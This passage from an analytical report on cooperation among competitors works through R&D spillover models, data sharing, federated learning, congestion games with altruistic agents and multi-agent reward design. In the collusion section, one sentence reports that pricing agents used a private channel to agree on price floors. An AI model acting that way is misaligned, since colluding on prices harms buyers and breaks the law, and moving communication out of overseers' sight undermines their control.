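d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, provide such a model. Two sellers first choose how much research to do and then, knowing each other's choice, how much to produce. In a version with simple numbers:

- The price is 22 minus total output.
- Each unit costs 10 to make before any research. A seller's own research, x, lowers this cost by x, and its rival's research lowers it by β times the rival's x.
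- Research costs x², so each further reduction is more expensive than the last.

The spillover β is the share of a seller's cost reduction that its rival gets for free. If β is 0.8, a seller that cuts its own unit cost by 1 also cuts its rival's by 0.8.

The output stage comes first in the calculation, because sellers choose their research with its effect on output in mind. If they compete on output, seller 1 makes

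q₁ = (12 + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂) / 3

units and earns q₁² − x₁². The formula for seller 2 is the same with the labels swapped.

One more unit of research by seller 1 therefore raises its own output by (2 − β)/3 and changes its rival's output by (2β − 1)/3. Since profit before research costs is the square of output, the resulting changes in profit are 2q(2 − β)/3 for seller 1 and 2q(2β − 1)/3 for its rival, when both make q units. The extra research costs 2x. A seller that competes in research counts only its own gain. Sellers that choose research together add the two effects, which sum to 2q(1 + β)/3. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

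- research when they compete in everything: x = q(2 − β)/3;
- research when they cooperate in research only: x = q(1 + β)/3.

If the sellers also cooperate on output, they share the monopoly quantity and set x = q(1 + β)/2. The table gives the results for a large and a small spillover.

| Spillover and arrangement | Research per seller | Total output | Buyers' gain | Joint profit | Total surplus |
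|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, compete in everything | 2.11 | 10.53 | 55.4 | 46.5 | 101.9 |
| 0.8, cooperate in research only | 3.75 | 12.50 | 78.1 | 50.0 | 128.1 |
| 0.8, cooperate in everything | 4.54 | 10.08 | 50.8 | 60.5 | 111.3 |
| 0.2, compete in everything | 3.16 | 10.53 | 55.4 | 35.5 | 90.9 |
| 0.2, cooperate in research only | 1.90 | 9.52 | 45.4 | 38.1 | 83.4 |
| 0.2, cooperate in everything | 2.20 | 7.32 | 26.8 | 43.9 | 70.7 |

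When the spillover is 0.8, total surplus is highest if sellers cooperate only in research, and buyers are better off than if sellers cooperate in everything or compete in everything. Cooperating in everything produces the most research, but buyers lose because the sellers restrict output. When the spillover is 0.2, competing in everything is best.

The two research rules agree when 2 − β = 1 + β, which gives a spillover of β = 0.5. A seller's research helps its rival by lowering the rival's costs, but it also hurts the rival by making the seller a stronger competitor. These effects cancel at β = 0.5. At higher spillovers the help is larger, so sellers that take each other's profits into account do more research than sellers that don't. At lower spillovers the harm is larger, so they do less research and total surplus falls too.

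The sellers' enthusiasm for cooperating is a poor guide to which case applies, because their joint profit rises when they cooperate in research at either spillover level and rises again when they extend the cooperation to output. Self-interest is therefore enough to make them start a useful research project, as supporters of coopetition say, but it also gives them a reason to start harmful ones.

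The spillover threshold of one half depends on each seller seeing the other's research before choosing its output. Leahy and Neary (1997), in *R&D in Oligopolistic Industries*, study sellers who make both decisions at once. Research then can't influence the rival's output and affects the rival only by helping it through spillovers, so joint research raises both research and output at any positive spillover.

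Cooperation can also change the spillover. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in a correction to their paper, expect more spillover from basic research than from applied development, and more between standardised products than between differentiated ones. They add that the spillover also depends on the agreement, and could reach 1 if the partners integrate their laboratories. The low surplus of 83.4 in the table is for two sellers who set their research budgets together but share no more of their results than before. If they can also share all their results, total surplus changes as follows.

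| | Each seller sets its own budget | They set budgets together |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover stays at 0.2 | 90.9 | 83.4 |
| They share all results | 99.9 | 161.3 |

Sharing results helps only a little if the sellers don't also set their research budgets jointly, because each seller does much less research when its rival gets the full benefit. Joint budgets do harm if the results aren't shared. Doing both raises total surplus by more than three quarters, so a useful agreement between rivals has to cover how much each contributes as well as who may use the results.

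### A single weight for research and output

Some firms can't set separate levels of cooperation for research and pricing. If a firm owns non-voting shares worth 20% of its only rival, it gains 20 cents from every dollar the rival earns, whether through better research or higher prices. Its cooperation weight is therefore 0.2 in both activities. López and Vives (2017) examine when such a weight is good for everyone in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*. They trace the weight to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who called it a coefficient of "effective sympathy" in 1881.

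As in the worked market, a higher weight reduces output at any given cost. It also encourages research if there are spillovers, because each seller values the savings it creates for the other. Unless demand has an unusual shape, López and Vives find three ranges:

- With small spillovers, a higher weight lowers both research and output, so total surplus falls.
- With intermediate spillovers, it raises research but still lowers output. Buyers lose, but total surplus may rise if the cost savings are large enough.
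- With large spillovers, it raises both, and buyers gain too.

The last range doesn't exist in every market. In López and Vives's main version, the sellers choose research and output at the same time, because firms often can't observe each other's research. With the numbers used above, two sellers with weight w then each make q = (12 + (1 + β)x)/(3 + w) units and set research at x = q(1 + wβ)/2. At a spillover of β = 0.8, a partial weight gives the highest total surplus.

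| Weight w in both activities | Research per seller | Total output | Buyers' gain | Joint profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 11.43 | 65.3 | 49.0 | 114.3 |
| 1/3 | 3.47 | 10.94 | 59.9 | 55.8 | 115.7 |
| 1 | 4.54 | 10.08 | 50.8 | 60.5 | 111.3 |

The improvement over self-interest is only about 1%, and the sellers get all of it. In this two-seller example, a small positive weight raises total surplus only if the spillover exceeds 0.71, and it never benefits buyers. With six sellers, buyers start to gain at a spillover of 0.54, because each seller's research lowers five others' costs. López and Vives likewise find that the weight that maximizes total surplus rises with the number of firms, the size of the spillover and the productivity of research. In one of their simulations, a positive weight raises total surplus once the spillover passes 0.4, but it benefits buyers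 only above 0.91.

A single weight does better if the sellers choose research first, as in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model. At a spillover of 0.8, total surplus is 102 under self-interest, 113 with a weight of 0.5 in both activities, and 117 with a weight of 0.75 in both. Full cooperation in research combined with competition on output raises it to 128. The average weight is also 0.5 in that case, so the gain of 15 over a weight of 0.5 in both activities comes from putting all the weight on research. This advantage can't appear in an environment that gives each agent one weight for everything, as Coopetition-Gym does.

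Real spillovers may lie close to the dividing lines. López and Vives cite Bloom and co-authors (2013), who estimated that a firm's stock of knowledge responds to another firm's research with an average sensitivity of 0.4 to 0.5. This sensitivity varies widely between industries, so we can't tell from the average whether a particular pair of firms should cooperate.

These models also hold the number of sellers fixed. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Free entry*, let firms decide whether to enter the market and find that more overlapping ownership mostly harms welfare, because it weakens competition and discourages entry. The main exceptions are industries where large-scale production is much cheaper, so having fewer firms saves a lot of money.

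### Sharing data with a rival

Training data, like research, can lower a firm's costs, and a firm that shares its data lowers its rival's costs too. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, worked out when two self-interested firms would agree to pool all their data. In their running example, taxi companies use trip records to train models that schedule drivers. More data lowers a company's cost per kilometre, but each additional record helps less than the one before.

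The companies share only if both expect higher profits. When they compete by choosing how many kilometres to supply, a company agrees if

(2 − s) × (fall in its own unit cost) > s × (cost advantage it gives up),

where s is the similarity of the two services, from 0 for unrelated services to 1 for identical ones. Companies with equal amounts of data give up no advantage, so they always share.

Suppose instead that the larger company has three times as much data as the smaller one, and that the part of the unit cost that data can reduce is 1 divided by the amount of data. Sharing lowers this cost from 1/3 to 1/4 for the larger company and from 1 to 1/4 for the smaller one. The larger company saves only 1/12 and loses a cost advantage of 2/3, so it agrees only if the similarity is below 0.22. For a harder learning task, in which this cost is 1 divided by the square root of the amount of data,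 the limit rises to 0.31. The smaller company would agree in both cases.

Total supply in this model depends on the sum of the two companies' costs, so pooling data always increases supply. The larger company can therefore block an exchange that would put more taxis on the road. This is a problem for coopetition, which relies on firms choosing to cooperate where that creates value. Firms that sell similar products to the same customers have the most relevant data for each other but the most to lose by sharing it.

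The companies can sometimes compromise by sharing only part of their data. Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that two companies choose how much data each will share so as to maximise the product of their gains. The smaller company then shares all its data. The larger one shares almost all of its data if the two are close in size and almost none if it is much larger. In simulations with three or four companies, the companies formed smaller data-sharing groups when their products were more similar or the learning task was easier.

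*Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) models firms whose profits depend on the precision of every firm's predictions. In the model, sharing data always makes a firm's own predictions more precise, but the firm can still lose customers if its competitors improve too much. A contract for partial sharing can make cooperation worthwhile.

### Training a joint model

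Rivals can also train a model together without exchanging raw data. In federated learning, each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the updated copy to a central server, which combines them into one shared model. Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, give the example of three private healthcare companies that want to detect diabetic eye disease from retinal images. Their images come from different kinds of patients, so a joint model would be more accurate, but the companies compete for some of the same customers.

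Nguyen and colleagues simulated ten such organisations under a scheme called CoCoGen+. Each has between 50 and 150 training images and can use generative AI to create up to 24,000 more. Synthetic images fill gaps in its data and improve the joint model, but they cost computing power and also help its rivals. An organisation's payoff is

gain from the joint model + compensation − competitive loss − computing costs.

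The competitive loss and the compensation both depend on how much more an organisation contributes than each rival. The scheme estimates this contribution gap by comparing their errors on their own training data, with a lower error counting as a larger contribution. For each rival,

- competitive loss = intensity of rivalry × value of the contribution to the rival × contribution gap;
- compensation = intensity of rivalry × compensation rate × contribution gap.

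Organisations that contribute less pay those that contribute more, so the payments add up to zero. In the main experiments, the compensation rate was 90 and the value to a rival ranged from 200 to 400, so the payments covered about 30% of a typical competitive loss.

The rate can't exceed what any organisation gains from a rival's contribution, or that organisation would do better to leave. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to Google News, which shut down in Spain after a 2014 law required it to pay publishers for links and excerpts.

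The table shows how much the organisations' combined payoff rose compared with ordinary federated learning without synthetic images or rivalry. The three image-recognition tasks are listed from easiest to hardest, and each figure is an average of 30 runs.

| Task and compensation | Low rivalry | Moderate rivalry | High rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, none | 48.9 | 24.7 | 7.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, rate of 90 | 50.8 | 33.4 | 18.0 |
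| CIFAR-10, none | 78.7 | 43.1 | 14.1 |
| CIFAR-10, rate of 90 | 81.2 | 56.4 | 32.6 |
| CIFAR-100, none | 399.4 | 330.1 | 237.8 |
| CIFAR-100, rate of 90 | 403.8 | 359.3 | 305.7 |

As rivalry went from low to high, the gain fell by 65% on the easiest task and by 24% on the hardest, even with compensation. Almost all of this loss came from organisations creating fewer synthetic images. When they created none, rivalry changed their combined payoff by at most 0.1.

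Compensation mattered most where rivalry was intense. With moderate rivalry, raising the compensation rate from 10 to 200 led organisations to create 107% more synthetic images on the easiest task and 33% more on the hardest. However, creating as many as possible left the organisations worse off than ordinary federated learning did on every task, because the computing costs exceeded the benefit.

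These results show how organisations respond to incentives that the researchers chose. The simulation has no product market and models rivalry only as a penalty in the payoff formula, so rivalry was bound to discourage contributions. The study also defines "social welfare" as the organisations' combined payoff. This excludes patients, who would gain from more accurate diagnoses even if the improvement came from a competitor's contribution. The full benefit of joint training could therefore be larger than the table shows, provided the organisations keep competing for those patients.

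### When joint research leads to collusion

Critics of coopetition doubt that firms can confine their cooperation to one activity. In the research model with a spillover of 0.8, sellers that already cooperate in research can raise their joint profit from 50 to 60.5 by also cooperating on output. Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, describe several ways a joint research project makes it easier to cooperate on output too. Partners own assets together, so if one firm undercuts the others, they can punish it by damaging a project it depends on. Sharing results makes their costs more similar, which helps them sustain an agreement on prices or output. Regular contact lets them signal that they are willing to cooperate.

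Duso and colleagues tested for collusion by looking at market shares. In the worked market, the price after costs is 12 minus total output, so with three sellers each makes 3 units and the price is 3. If two of them start a joint project and use it to collude, they cut their combined output from 6 to 4, and the third seller raises its output from 3 to 4. The partners' market share falls from 67% to 50%, and the price rises to 4. If the project instead lowers the partners' unit costs by 1 and they continue to compete, they make 3.5 units each and the third seller makes 2.5. Their share rises to 74%, and buyers pay less. A project can have both effects, but a falling share indicates that collusion outweighs the savings.

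Duso and colleagues applied this test to American research ventures registered under a 1984 law that promised them milder antitrust scrutiny, correcting for the fact that firms choose whether to join. On average, joining a venture did not significantly change a firm's market share. Ventures between firms that did not compete with each other raised their members' shares, as cost savings would, but ventures between direct competitors lowered them. The drop was clearest when overlapping ventures connected many competitors. They estimate that such a network becomes a problem once it includes about 18% of a firm's direct competitors.

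Other evidence links joint research to collusion. Duso and colleagues mention a 1990 case against six large oil companies for sharing price information, all of which also took part in registered ventures. They also cite Helland and Goeree (2010), who found that fewer firms joined research ventures after the US strengthened its leniency programme for cartel members in 1993. If firms had been joining only to do research, a tougher policy on cartels should have had little effect on how many joined.

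Supporters of coopetition can reply that this evidence counts against large networks of direct competitors but not against other kinds of joint research. Even when joint research leads to collusion, total surplus may be higher than without any cooperation. In the research model with a spillover of 0.8, total surplus is 111 when the sellers cooperate in everything and 102 when they compete in everything, although buyers are worse off when the sellers cooperate. With a spillover of 0.2, cooperating in everything lowers total surplus from 91 to 71.

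The reply is weakest in markets with few sellers. Two firms that make up a whole market can't cooperate and stay below the 18% limit, yet most of the models used to support joint research have only two firms. The market-share test would not detect collusion in such a market, because it works only when there are outsiders whose sales can grow.

Pooling data could make it easier for learning agents to collude on price. Two retailers that train on the same records may end up with similar forecasts and similar costs, and their agents need a channel for exchanging data. Anthropic's pricing agents used a private channel to agree on price floors. The benefits of sharing data therefore depend on whether the retailers can prevent their agents from using the channel to agree on prices.

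## Is a partial mix better than either extreme?

Supporters of competition, of prosocial agents and of coopetition disagree about whether a partial mix of cooperation and self-interest leaves people better off than either extreme, whether such a mix would last once less cooperative agents start to earn more, and whether rules can hold it in place. On the first question, in the prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 1/3, any weight above 1/3 works as well as full cooperation. But in traffic models where some drivers care about the delays they cause, a half-altruistic population does worse on some road networks than either a selfish or an altruistic one.

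### Altruists and selfish drivers on the same roads

Suppose two roads connect the same two towns. The first always takes one hour. The second takes x hours when a share x of drivers use it, so it takes half an hour with half the drivers and an hour with all of them. Selfish drivers all choose the second road, since it never takes longer than the first, so everyone spends an hour travelling.

An altruistic driver also counts the delay it causes others. One more driver on the second road spends x hours there and adds a total of x hours to everyone else's journeys, so an altruist treats the road as taking 2x hours. It switches to the first road, which takes an hour, once more than half of the drivers are on the second. If half of all drivers are altruists, they take the first road, while the selfish half take the second and spend 30 minutes. The average falls from 60 minutes to 45, the lowest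 possible, so making the other drivers altruistic too would not reduce it further.

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, cites earlier proofs that this example is typical of simple networks. If the roads run side by side and every driver can use all of them, adding altruists to a selfish population never increases total delay. Brown then shows how this result fails when altruists have fewer roads to choose from. The example below puts simple numbers on Brown's three-road network. Half of the drivers can't use road 3, and only they may become altruists.

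| Road | Travel time in hours | Drivers when all are selfish | Drivers when the restricted half are altruists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | none | the altruistic half |
| 2 | 2 × share of drivers on it | the restricted half | the selfish half |
| 3 (closed to the restricted half) | 1 | the other half | none |
| Average time | | 1 | 1.5 |

When everyone is selfish, the restricted drivers take road 2, which then takes an hour, and the others take road 3. This arrangement gives the lowest possible average journey time. Now suppose the restricted drivers become altruists. Each spends an hour on road 2 and adds a total of an hour to other people's journeys. An altruist counts both hours, so is willing to switch to road 1, which takes two hours. But when the altruists switch, selfish drivers from road 3 replace them until road 2 takes an hour again, so each altruist travels for an extra hour without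 shortening anyone else's journey.

If the drivers on road 3 were altruists too, they would stay there, and the average would return to one hour. Both extremes therefore reach the best possible outcome on this network, while an even mix makes the average trip 50% longer. The altruists are indifferent between roads 1 and 2, so this slower outcome is the worst of several equilibria. If road 1 took 1.9 hours instead, they would strictly prefer it, and the only equilibrium would have an average of 1.45 hours.

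Brown calls the worst possible ratio of delay with some altruists to delay with none the "perversity index". For travel times that rise in a straight line with traffic, it is

1 + (share of altruists or share of selfish drivers, whichever is smaller).

The index is 1.25 when a quarter of the drivers are altruists and peaks at 1.5 when half are. The proof covers networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. The possible harm is larger when travel times rise more steeply with traffic, and the index reaches 3 if they rise with the fourth power of traffic.

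With straight-line travel times, the price of anarchy is 4/3, so purely selfish drivers never spend more than a third longer on the road than they need to. An even mix can therefore increase travel time by a larger factor over purely selfish driving than purely selfish driving does over the optimum. But the two worst cases occur on different networks. Selfish driving reaches the 4/3 ratio on the two-road network, where altruists eliminate the excess travel time completely. Brown's result doesn't imply that an even mix is worse on an average network.

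The altruists on the three-road network do harm by giving up space to drivers who already had an equally good alternative. Considerate agents in a queue for computing power could make the same mistake if they left a fast server to agents with a fast server of their own. Altruists can do harm even when every driver can use every route, as in the more complicated networks Brown cites.

### A small weight for every agent

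Brown's drivers are either fully altruistic or fully selfish, and each adds a negligible amount of traffic. In another version of the game, a limited number of agents each slow the others noticeably, and all have the same cooperation weight w. If delay rises linearly with traffic, total delay in the worst equilibrium can be (5 + 4w)/(2 + w) times the minimum. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* proves that total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + w) times the minimum, and generalises the worst-case formula to agents with different weights.

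| Weight w | Worst equilibrium | Upper limit for the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

(For selfish agents the limit of 2 is loose, and the exact figure is about 1.58.)

When agents care about others, the worst equilibrium gets worse, but the best one is guaranteed to be better. Both changes occur because a selfish agent moves whenever it gains, while a prosocial agent may stay put if its move would hurt somebody. More outcomes therefore become stable, including some bad ones. At w = 1, the optimum is also stable, because no single move can lower the total cost further.

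An example with only two agents and two servers shows this. Each agent has a server nearby but is currently using the other's. Every agent on a server adds 1 to the delay of all who use it, and using the distant server adds another 1.5 for moving data.

| Situation | First agent's cost | Second agent's cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the distant server | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Only the first has moved to its nearby server | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
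| Both use the nearby server | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A selfish first agent moves because its cost falls from 2.5 to 2. The second agent now shares a distant server and moves too, which brings the total cost down to 2. Two full altruists stay where they are because the first move would raise the total from 5 to 5.5. That move lowers the first agent's cost by 0.5 and raises the other's by 1, so agents get stuck once the weight they give each other's costs exceeds 1/2. In this game, a weight of 0.4 leads to the best outcome, while a weight of 1 may lead to a total cost 2.5 times as high. If the agents could agree to swap servers, they would not get stuck at any weight.

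The limits on the worst equilibrium also apply to some learning agents that never settle on a Nash equilibrium. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* extends them to repeated play in which each agent's average result ends up at least as good as if it had always made its best fixed choice. For an agent with a cooperation weight, this comparison must use its weighted objective, not its own cost alone.

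Caring about others does the most damage when agents split the cost of something they share. Suppose ten agents divide the cost C of a data centre equally, and an equally good one is available for 1 in total. An agent that switches alone pays the full 1, while the other nine split C. A selfish agent stays if its share, C/10, is no more than 1. An agent that gives weight w to the others' costs also counts the increase in their bill, so it stays if C is no more than 10/(1 − w). The group can therefore get stuck paying up to 10 times the necessary cost if its agents are selfish, 20 times at w = 0.5, and any multiple at w = 1.

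Other kinds of game give different results, again for the worst equilibrium:

| Game | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents share the cost of facilities | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Agents choose routes through a network | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Agents add resources whose extra value shrinks as others add more | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each agent picks one machine from the same list | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

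In the last game, an agent's move affects only the machine it leaves and the machine it joins, and every agent has the same options. Altruism always helps here, but for a given average level, it helps more when all agents are equally altruistic. The proven limit is 1.2 when half the agents are fully altruistic and half are selfish, and 1.14 when every agent has a weight of 0.5. These limits assume that each agent settles on one machine. If agents choose at random, the worst case can be close to 2 at any weight.

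A weight above 1, where an agent cares more about others than about itself, is riskier. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (Bilò, 2013) reviews results for this range. In the network game, the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad if even one agent values another's cost more than its own. When agents choose from the same machines, the benefit of altruism starts to shrink once the weight exceeds 1, and beyond about 2.3 the worst case is worse than with selfish agents.

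### Loyalty to one's own group

Companies that run many agents may want each one to help the company's other agents and ignore everybody else's. This is also a mix of cooperation and self-interest, and it can be worse than either extreme. *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare* (Han, Soloviev and Wang, 2019) compares agents that minimise their own cost, everyone's cost, or their group's cost.

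One of their examples, about people choosing between two circles of friends, works equally well with four agents choosing between two trading platforms. Company A owns agents A1 and A2, and company B owns B1 and B2. Two agents can trade only if they use the same platform. A1 and A2 each gain 1 from trading with each other, as do B1 and B2. But A1 and B1 each gain 2 from trading with each other, as do A2 and B2.

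If all four use one platform, each earns 3, for a total of 12. Suppose instead that company A's agents use one platform and company B's use the other, so that each earns 1 and the total is 4. A1 considers switching:

- It would gain 2 from B1 and lose 1 from A2, so a selfish A1 switches.
- B1 would gain 2 and A2 would lose 1, so the total for all four would rise by 2, and a fully altruistic A1 switches too.
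- Company A's two agents would gain 2 and lose 2 between them, so an A1 that is loyal to its company has no reason to switch.

The loyal agents can stay apart even though everyone would earn three times as much together. Company A could avoid this outcome by moving both of its agents at once, which would raise its income by 4. Han and colleagues assume that group members can't coordinate like this, which is more plausible for a large political movement than for a company's software. But in some of their other games, the bad equilibria survive even when group members coordinate.

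The same pattern appears in each type of game studied. The figures show how many times worse the worst equilibrium can be than the optimum.

| Game | Selfish | Fully altruistic | Loyal to own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two circles | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Dividing effort among joint projects, contributions add up | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Dividing effort among joint projects, each partner's effort pays increasing returns | 2 | 2 | 4 |
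| Choosing routes through a network | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

Uneven concern, where each agent may care about some agents and not others, can be worse still. If no agent cares more about another than about itself, Bilò proves that the worst equilibrium in the network game has a total cost exactly 17/3 (about 5.7) times the optimum. Concern doesn't have to follow group boundaries, so one agent may care about a second, and the second about a third, while the first ignores the third.

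Sellers that value each other's profits and ignore their buyers are also loyal to one group. The harm they do in the worked market doesn't depend on the agents happening to reach a bad equilibrium.

### Training on a mixed reward

All these ratios describe the worst case. Training experiments show where agents actually end up, at least in small simulated worlds.

Early work concentrated on the stag hunt, where Peysakhovich and Lerer found in 2018 that prosocial learners reach the good equilibrium more often than selfish ones. A stag hunt with payoffs 3, 1, 2 and 0 suggests why. A selfish agent cooperates only if it thinks its partner will cooperate with a probability above 1/2. For an agent that puts weight w on its partner's payoff, the required probability is (1 − w)/(2 + 2w), which is 1/6 at w = 0.5 and zero at w = 1, so a half weight brings most of the benefit. Early in training, when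 partners behave almost at random, the lower threshold can decide which equilibrium the agents learn.

Durugkar and co-authors (2020) studied training agents on a mixture of their own reward and a shared one, as did Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021) in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. If the shared reward is the group's total, its weight in the mixture is the cooperation weight w.

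Full weight on the group reward looks like the obvious choice for maximising the group's total, but it makes learning harder. Suppose ten agents' rewards vary at random from round to round, independently and by the same amount. One agent tries an action that adds 1 to its own reward. In the group total, that gain is mixed with random variation from all ten agents, so the variance is ten times as high, and the agent needs about ten times as many trials to detect the gain. At w = 0.5 the variance is only 1 + 9 × 0.25 = 3.25 times as high. Lowering the weight therefore removes most of the noise while the agent still takes some account of its effect on others. (Effects on others become harder to learn at a low weight, so the saving isn't free.)

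A shared reward also allows free-riding. An agent that does nothing still receives a reward when the others work. A simple learning rule credits whatever the agent was doing at the time, so the agent may learn to be idle. Engineers call the task of working out which agents earned a shared reward the credit-assignment problem.

Ivanov and colleagues propose BAROCCO, a method in which each agent learns separate estimates of its own future reward and the group's. The group estimate uses techniques from team games for estimating each agent's contribution. The agent combines the two estimates only when it chooses an action. This keeps the clear private signal and makes the group signal easier to learn from.

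They find that fully social agents may concentrate all the reward in one agent, while agents with some self-interest refuse to sacrifice their own reward in this way. They give the example of a self-driving car that waits at a crossroads indefinitely because letting others pass lowers the average travel time. In some of their experiments, the less social agents were both fairer and more efficient. Fully social agents aim directly at the group's total reward, so their lower efficiency must come from difficulty in learning or from settling on a poor equilibrium. Better training methods could therefore reduce the advantage of a partial weight.

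### Populations with different preferences

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) asked whether agents learn better in a varied population. They gave each agent a target division of rewards, expressed as an angle. At 0° the target is to keep the whole reward, at 45° to earn as much as the average of the others, and at 90° to leave everything to the others. Each agent maximises its own reward minus a penalty for straying from its target, so its own reward still counts even at 90°, and the angle can't be converted into a cooperation weight.

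Each population had 30 agents, which played in random groups of five for 1,000 steps at a time. The researchers trained 12 uniform and 80 varied populations on each of two games, Cleanup (the river-cleaning game described earlier) and HarvestPatch (where a patch of apples never grows back if an agent picks its last apple). The table gives the average total reward.

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
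|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Varied, average 60° | 861 | 319 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

In Cleanup, the varied populations with an average of 75° earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists, but in HarvestPatch the uniform altruists earned a third more than the varied populations. This may be because Cleanup requires some agents to clean while others pick, whereas HarvestPatch requires the same restraint from everyone.

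The experiment can't establish that variety caused the gain in Cleanup. McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population at 75°, so their best varied group differs from the uniform altruists in its average as well as its variety. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, the varied populations did only slightly better in either game, and results differed widely between runs. Agents within each varied population were also fairly similar, with a typical spread of 6 to 11 degrees around the average. A 75° population therefore consisted of strongly other-regarding agents, and its results provide little evidence about mixing altruists with selfish agents.

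Rewards were also less equal among uniform altruists than in most other populations. A few agents collected most of the reward, and some others cleaned regardless of what the rest of their group did. McKee and colleagues regard this rigid specialisation as a failure, because an agent that always cleans hasn't learned to respond to its partners.

*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) describes a method meant to prevent this without putting a fixed weight on the group's return. At every training step, an agent calculates which change to its policy would most improve its own return and which would most improve the group's average. It blends the two changes if they are compatible. If they conflict, it starts with the change that improves whichever return is lower and removes the part that would reduce the other return.

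Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers. Increasing the first by 1 helps the agent, while the group would benefit most from lowering the first by 1 and raising the second by 1. If the agent earns less than average, the method raises both numbers by 0.5. A small step in that direction helps the agent without lowering the group's average. An agent stuck with the cleaning therefore shifts towards picking apples when it can do so without harming the group.

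Kim and Sycara report that their method achieves higher social welfare than the methods they compared it to, while preserving fairness. They also prove that each agent's return approaches the group average, assuming conflicts keep recurring during training. An agent's update is guaranteed not to reduce its own return or the group average, but it can still reduce another agent's return.

### Three reward types in twenty environments

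Coopetition-Gym (2026) makes it possible to compare no weight, partial weight and full weight in the same environments. Pant and Yu trained 16 learning algorithms on 20 environments with two to six agents each, repeating every combination with at least seven random starting points. In each environment, an agent repeatedly decides how much of its budget to put into cooperation. The researchers kept the underlying payoffs fixed and changed only the reward that the agents learned from:

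- The private reward is the agent's own payoff.
- The integrated reward adds each partner's payoff, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1.
- The cooperative reward is the average payoff of all agents.

The weights in the integrated reward reflect how much each side depends on the other. In their model of Samsung and Sony's joint venture in LCD screens, Pant and Yu gave Sony a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff and Samsung a weight of 0.64 on Sony's, because Sony depended more on Samsung's factories.

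The kind of algorithm that did best changed between the private and integrated rewards in 11 of the 20 environments. In a model of Apple's App Store, agents that learned independently beat agents trained with shared information by 8.1% under the private reward, but trailed them by 1.7% under the integrated reward and 3.5% under the cooperative reward. Studies of the same market could therefore reach different conclusions about whether a partial weight helps if they test different algorithms.

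Pant and Yu also calculate how much of an agent's return under the integrated reward comes from including partners' payoffs. The median is 60% in environments about collective action, about 30% in those about mutual dependence or reciprocity, and 24% in those about trust. These percentages don't necessarily measure gains from cooperation, because the recorded returns appear to include partners' weighted payoffs. If two agents earn 100 each and each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's payoff, each one's recorded return is 150, and a third of it comes from the partner even if neither agent has changed its behaviour.

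When n agents earn the same amount and fully value each other's payoffs, adding partners' payoffs to the recorded return gives a share of 1 − 1/n even if their behavior doesn't change. Pant and Yu report roughly that pattern for larger groups in the collective-action environments, so we can't tell from the shares whether a partial weight raised the joint payoff. The few negative values are more informative. In five of 287 pairings of an algorithm with an environment, all involving trust, the recorded return fell when partners' payoffs were added. If those payoffs were positive, the agents must have learned to behave worse.

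Training failures don't show that one reward type is better either. In a six-agent model of the Apache software project, three related algorithms produced invalid numbers in all 78 runs with the integrated or cooperative reward, while 35 of 39 runs with the private reward succeeded. But in a negotiation environment, another algorithm ended with negative returns in three of seven runs under the private reward and did well under the integrated one. Pant and Yu haven't determined whether the Apache failures come from the partners' payoffs, the added noise or the larger numbers. If the larger numbers are the cause, rescaling the rewards might fix the problem without changing any agent's cooperation weight.

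In the collective-action environments, the most reliable independent learner, ISAC, settled on putting 35% to 45% of its budget into cooperation. It earned about 1% more than the best policy that always takes the same action. This moderate level of effort is different from a moderate cooperation weight, since even a fully cooperative herder puts only a limited number of animals on the pasture.

### Different weights for different agents

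A uniform weight may be the wrong choice when agents have different jobs. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider two cars that meet at a crossing without traffic lights. If both strongly prefer speed, they may crash, and if both strongly prefer safety, they may both wait. They do better if one is inclined to go and the other to yield.

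Wang and colleagues turn this into a small game they can solve exactly. Two agents each choose a number that varies randomly around an average they learn. The team does best when the first agent's average is 1/2 and the second's is −1/2. Each agent also receives two guiding rewards, one for being close to +1 and one for being close to −1, and divides a total weight of 1 between them. These are weights on goals rather than on cooperation, but the same question arises of whether everyone should have the same mix.

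| Weights on +1 and −1 | Averages the agents learn | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents: 1/2 and 1/2 (best shared weights) | 1/4 and −1/4 | −1.5625 |
| First agent: 3/4 and 1/4; second agent: 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/2 and −1/2 | −1.5 |
| The same weights, swapped | 0 and 0 | −1.75 |

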